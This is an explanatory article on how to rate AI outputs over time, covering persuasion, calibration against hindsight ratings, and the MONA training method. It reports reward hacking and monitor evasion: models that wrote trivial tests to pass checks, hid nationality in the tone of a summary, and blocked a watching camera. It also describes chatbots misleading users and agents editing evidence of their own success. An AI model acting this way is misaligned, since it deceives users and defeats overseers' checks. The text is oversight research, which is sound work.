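1. Will anyone be able to check how it turned out, and how soon?
2. How much of its appeal could be persuasion?
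3. What would a wrong rating cost?

If a reliable check takes minutes, the evaluator should run it, and the other two questions hardly matter. If the outcome takes months or never comes, ratings depend on what the output led people to believe. Persuasion can then affect ratings most when raters can't check the claims themselves and developers have already trained the model on immediate ratings. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, immediate ratings tracked true utility only for the chatbot that hadn't been trained on them. A quick test is to have a random half of the raters read an independent summary of the facts before they rate. If their ratings are much lower, the other half probably relied on the output's version of the facts.

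Mistaken ratings can do more harm when the AI gives medical advice, which can kill someone if it's bad, than when the worst result is an evening wasted on a bad film. The harm also depends on how the developer uses the ratings. A developer who uses them to choose between two versions can reverse a wrong choice, but training on them spreads the raters' mistakes to answers that no human rated.

### Code, medical advice, policy and morals

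| Output | When the outcome appears | Room for persuasion | What to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Seconds, if there are tests | Small | Test results, plus immediate ratings of clarity |
| Medical advice | Weeks to years | Large for patients, smaller for doctors | Immediate ratings from doctors, then hindsight ratings from a random sample of patients |
| Argument for a policy | Years, or never | Large | Immediate ratings from people who have read both sides, then delayed ratings for a subset |
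| Moral question | Never | Large, and hard to tell from learning | Several judgements from the same people at different times |

Reading code is a poor substitute for running it. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) had GPT-4o-mini read solutions to programming problems and estimate the chance that each would pass its tests. They adjusted these estimates to fit the actual pass rate of GPT-4o's code. The adjusted estimates were still 6.5 percentage points too high for GPT-4o-mini's own code, and 28 points too high for deliberately buggy code. An immediate rating can still show whether an explanation is clear, which tests can't. Other faults, such as code that is hard to modify, take months to appear, so the people who maintain the code should rate it again later.

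Patients' ratings can miss bad medical advice even when they are collected after the outcome, because the worst outcomes can be rare. Suppose a chatbot tells people to ignore a kind of chest pain that is harmless for 98 in 100 and disastrous for the other two. If 100 people follow the advice, there is a 13% chance that none of them comes to harm (0.98^100), and then all 100 may rate it highly. It would also be wrong to let patients follow untested advice to see what happens. Doctors should therefore rate the advice before any patient sees it. Their ratings are immediate, but they can compare the advice with what happened to thousands of earlier patients. After release, hindsight ratings from patients are useful because they can reveal problems that doctors didn't foresee, such as people misreading a dose.

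Most cities won't introduce a road charge, so there may never be an outcome to check an argument for one against. Waiting a month before collecting ratings removes some of the persuasion, but in the UK experiments about 40% of the effect on policy attitudes remained after that long. Asking raters to read the best opposing case first is faster and probably removes more. Someone else should check the facts, since readers are bad at noticing false claims. Delayed ratings for a subset can then help flag problems. If one argument's ratings fall much further than its rivals' within a month, its early appeal may have been mostly persuasion. Waiting longer adds little if persuasion fades fastest at the start, as the follow-ups suggest.

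Moral questions are the hardest case, because a later judgement isn't necessarily better. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions per session, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six of the cases came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to these repeated cases changed 6–20% of the time, depending on the case. Cases with more trade-offs were less stable.

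Some participants' choices came to depend on fewer features of the patients. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or tired of weighing eight features at once. Other participants' choices shifted without a clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues leave open whether an AI system should follow the earlier judgement, the later one, an average or neither.

Repeating cases within a session, as the study did, helps distinguish noise from a change of mind. If someone contradicts herself as often within a session as between sessions, the changes are probably noise, and averaging her answers makes sense. If she is consistent on each day but differs between days, she may have changed her mind, and the evaluator should ask her why. This design requires many participants. Of the 1,227 people who passed the study's attention checks, only 132 completed all five sessions.

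### Calibrating immediate ratings

Few developers can afford late ratings (delayed or hindsight) for every output. With calibration, they collect them for a sample and use it to correct the rest:

1. Collect an immediate rating for every output.
2. Pick a random subset, and ask the same people to rate those outputs again later or once they know the outcome.
3. Use the subset to work out what late rating each immediate rating predicts.
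4. Replace every immediate rating with its prediction.

Suppose that, in the subset, answers first rated five stars average 3.8 in hindsight and those first rated four stars average 3.5. A version of the chatbot whose initial ratings are half fives and half fours then scores 3.65 instead of 4.5. The subset has to be random because people who come back unprompted often have a complaint. If some of those invited don't respond, the evaluator can reweight the responses of those who do, as in any follow-up study.

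Economists have a general form of this method. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, wanted to estimate effects that take years to appear, such as the effect of job training on employment. Their surrogate index is a prediction of the late outcome from several early measures:

surrogate index = average late outcome among people with the same early measures and background

Researchers calculate the index using data on people whose early and late outcomes they already know. They then compare the average index in the treatment and control groups of a new experiment, without waiting for the late outcome.

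Athey and colleagues tested this on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used three other sites to build an index that predicts later employment from early employment, earnings and benefits. Using only the first six quarters of data, the index's estimate came close to the programme's measured effect over nine years. Its standard error was also 35% smaller, because the index leaves out chance events in people's later careers.

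The method needs random assignment, or something equivalent, and two assumptions. *Surrogacy* means that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measures. Once a researcher knows someone's early measures, learning whether that person had the training should not change the prediction of their late outcome. *Comparability* means that early measures predict late outcomes in the same way in the old data and the new experiment.

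For AI ratings, the treatment is a new version of the chatbot, the early measure is the immediate rating, and the late outcome is the hindsight rating. Surrogacy then means that answers immediately rated five stars get the same hindsight rating, on average, whether they come from the new version or the old one.

### How a persuasive model breaks the calibration

Athey and colleagues illustrate the danger with advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were more likely to buy, so clicks predicted sales. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks without making anyone want the product, so sales predictions based on the past relationship between clicks and sales will be too high.

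The error can be just as large for AI advice. In Liang and colleagues' human study, the two chatbots had almost the same average immediate rating. An evaluator who calibrated on the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings would have predicted a hindsight rating of about 3.7 for the other, but it was actually 2.65. Surrogacy failed because the other chatbot gave much worse advice, and the immediate ratings didn't reflect this.

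Adding early measures that are harder to influence makes surrogacy more plausible. In the advertising example, Athey and colleagues suggest adding time spent on the seller's website. For a chatbot, an evaluator could add a fact-checker's score, so that a model would have to fool both the customer and the fact-checker.

An evaluator can also test the calibration on every new version, as Landesberg and Narayan propose. The evaluator gets the expensive rating for a small random sample of the new version's answers and checks whether the predictions are right on average. Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 prompts, with a small AI model as the cheap judge and GPT-5 as the expensive one. A calibration learned from one version held for three others. It failed for a version told to confuse and mislead users, overestimating that version's quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

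That is encouraging, but the misleading version was blatant, and both judges read the answers without seeing any outcome. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a sample would catch a subtle persuader. A rough calculation gives the number of late ratings needed for an 80% chance of detecting an error, if individual late ratings miss their predictions by a standard deviation of 1.5 stars:

late ratings needed = (2.8 × 1.5 / size of the error)²

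An error of 1.1 stars, as in the shopping study, would take about 15 late ratings, and an error of 0.3 stars about 200.

It is still unclear how often early and late measures disagree for chatbots, but online platforms have studied the question for years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of the experts thought that changes rarely look good in a short experiment and turn out bad, or the reverse. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

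But the exceptions are mostly changes to content quality, which should worry AI developers most. Facebook switched off several quality filters for a random group of users, and the filters against clickbait and pages full of advertisements had the largest effect. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos and lost 0.5% of watch time within three weeks, but by three months watch time had risen above the comparison group's. A flattering chatbot is more like clickbait than like a new page layout. The platforms measured how much people used a product, so even their long-term figures don't show whether users were better off.

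The workshop's experts agreed that nobody can validate an early measure without running at least some long experiments. They also warned that a relation between early and later measures learned from one kind of change may not hold for another. Suppose people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification that day, with no effect on day-60 activity.

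Learning the relation by comparing versions can also make early ratings seem to predict late ones better than they do. If one version happens to get unusually cheerful raters, both its early and late averages will be high. As a remedy, Sigerson and colleagues describe splitting each version's users at random and taking the early average from one half and the late average from the other.

### Dividing a budget

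Suppose a developer has $10,000 to estimate a chatbot's average hindsight rating. An immediate rating costs $1 and a hindsight rating $16, the same ratio as between Landesberg and Narayan's two AI judges. In a simple case, their rule for the best split is:

late ratings / immediate ratings = √(cost of immediate / cost of late) × √(variation not predicted / variation predicted)

"Variation predicted" is the share of the variation in late ratings that immediate ratings explain. If it is 50%, the ratio is √(1/16) × √(0.5/0.5), or one late rating for every four immediate ones. The table shows the best split in several cases, again assuming that a single late rating has a standard deviation of 1.5 stars.

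| Variation predicted | Immediate ratings | Late ratings | Typical error of the average (stars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No immediate ratings collected | 0 | 625 | 0.060 |
| 25% | 1,260 | 546 | 0.059 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 500 | 0.053 |
| 90% | 4,290 | 357 | 0.033 |

The mixed design is hardly better than late ratings alone unless immediate ratings predict late ones well. Spending everything on 10,000 immediate ratings would reduce the chance error to 0.015 stars, but the average would still have been about 1.1 stars too high for the misleading chatbot in the shopping study.

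*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) finds that the benefit of combining cheap and expensive raters also depends on whether the cheap rater's errors are larger for some items than others. If they are, the evaluator can use more of the expensive ratings on the items with larger errors, such as answers full of claims the cheap rater can't check, and then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

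A developer comparing ten versions should collect some late ratings for every version, including those with low immediate ratings. Collecting late ratings only for the two or three versions with the best immediate ratings may exclude the most honest one.

### What goes wrong with late ratings

Slow feedback is the most obvious problem. If outcomes take six months to appear and a developer releases a new model every two months, late ratings describe a model that few people still use. An evaluator can see how much this matters by fitting the calibration separately for each past version. If the calibration keeps changing, late ratings of past versions are a poor guide to the current model.

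It is also hard to know what caused a result, since a patient may recover because of the advice, the pharmacist or luck. Assigning versions at random deals with this, as in the British trial of personal advice, but uneven return rates can still bias the comparison. The evaluator should therefore compare return rates by immediate rating as well as by version. If 80% of satisfied users come back and only 50% of dissatisfied ones do, the late average will be too high.

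Knowing the outcome can also distort a person's judgement. One such distortion is hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them one of several endings. Those people judged the ending they had read to be more likely than people who were told no ending did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Outcome bias is a related error in judging the quality of a decision. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked people to rate decisions such as whether to operate on a patient. People rated the same decision as better when it turned out well, even though the decision-maker had the same information in both cases.

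Outcome bias partly averages out when there are many ratings. Suppose one treatment works for 92% of patients and another for 80%, and raters judge advice only by the result. If we randomly pair patients who got different treatments, only the better treatment works in 0.92 × 0.20, or 18%, of pairs, and only the worse one works in 0.08 × 0.80, or 6%. The advice to use the better treatment therefore wins about three times as often, even though each rater is judging unfairly.

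Hindsight bias may do more lasting damage, because it can lead raters to reward overconfidence. Suppose one chatbot says there is a 70% chance that a repair will fix a laptop, and another says it certainly will. The repair works 70% of the time. If raters who see the result feel it was obvious all along, they will prefer the overconfident chatbot in 70% of comparisons, and training on their ratings will teach chatbots to stop mentioning doubt. An evaluator can test for this by showing raters the same answer with randomly assigned outcomes. One remedy is to show each rater ten simulated outcomes, seven good and three bad, instead of one.

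Simulators introduce their own errors, such as consistently overrating one brand. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may miss outcomes that unfold in several stages. An evaluator can check for these errors by comparing the simulator's predictions with real outcomes for a small sample of each kind of product or advice.

### Training on late ratings

Delayed ratings may be accurate when a developer only uses them to check a model, but less accurate once the developer trains on them. Suppose two styles of answer are equally good, but one gets two extra stars from flattery and the other gets one extra star from a misleading argument. After a month, 10% of the flattery's effect remains, compared with 90% of the argument's. Immediate ratings would favor the flattering style by one star, but ratings a month later would favor the misleading style, which would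 have 0.9 extra stars to the flattering style's 0.2. Training on delayed ratings instead of immediate ones would therefore favor longer-lasting persuasion, which is arguably worse for users.

This is a prediction from Goodhart's law, and none of the experiments described so far tested it. But it is a good reason to keep some late ratings out of training, so that the developer has an independent check. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) shows that the choice of what to optimise matters in ordinary business too. It compared ways of deciding which customers to target, judged by revenue over 18 months. Optimising directly for the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the status quo, while a surrogate index gave a good estimate of the 18-month effect after the first month.

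Some developers would rather learn from what users do and write than ask them for ratings. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) and *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) are both about this kind of training. Sometimes a user's next message reports an outcome, such as that the code crashed, which gives the developer a free hindsight judgement within minutes. Most messages don't report one, and a user who has just believed a false claim will probably reply with thanks. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* cites a 2025 conference paper whose title calls user feedback in conversations "noisy as a learning signal". *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a way to train models on written criticism, which is richer feedback, but warns that it could make them better at producing persuasive text.

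Hindsight ratings avoid the problem of lasting persuasion only if the system can't affect what the rater later sees. A shopping chatbot could recommend laptops whose faults appear after the rating is due, or talk customers out of comparing prices. An AI agent that carries out tasks has more ways to do this, because it may write the report or run the test that people use to judge its work.

### MONA: rating the plan instead of the result

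Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed a training method for this problem at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each action for everything that follows from it:

ordinary value of an action = reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

If a system can earn more at step 5 by interfering with the evaluation at step 1, this formula teaches it to interfere. MONA, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", leaves out the later rewards and substitutes an overseer's forecast:

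MONA value of an action = reward now + overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be

The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to. Interfering at step 1 then earns nothing extra unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea. The system can still learn long plans, but only if their steps make sense to the overseer.

The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three small settings:

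| Task | How ordinary training cheated | With MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote correct but trivial tests, then poor code that passed them | Lower measured reward, but better code on independent tests |
| Summarise a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decide from the summary | Hid nationality in the tone of the summary | Decided about as well as possible without using nationality |
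| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and pushed in two blocks | Pushed in one block |

In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. The ordinarily trained model described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. It almost never triggered the monitor for mentions of nationality.

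In a further experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast in the loan task with a simulated result. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from each summary, and the outcome became the approval score. The cheating came back because summaries that hinted at nationality led to better results. The researchers present this as a concrete example of how hindsight feedback can fail. They argue that using forecasts and dealing with sycophancy by other means will be safer for future systems more capable than people.

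In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used the original team's released data to confirm the camera result. The system cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA. The overseer in that comparison had perfect foresight. When Heath replaced it with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour, the best system still never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, while the original work used about a million, so the system may have needed more training. The result doesn't yet show that an imperfect overseer can keep a system both honest and useful.

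MONA also brings back the weakness of immediate ratings, because an overseer who forecasts how useful an action will be is making the same kind of judgement as the student who gives a laptop recommendation five stars before buying anything. Farquhar and colleagues find that the system still has an incentive to make a human rater think its action will turn out well, and they state that MONA can't fix sycophancy in single answers. This kind of cheating can become more likely if the system explains its action before the overseer scores it.

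Whether to collect hindsight ratings or forecasts depends on what the system can influence. A chatbot that gives one answer about a television can change what the customer expects but not the television's resolution, so hindsight ratings are safer. Forecasts are better for an agent that works for days and can edit the evidence of its own success. Ideally, they come from overseers who check the agent's claims independently and approve steps small enough to understand.
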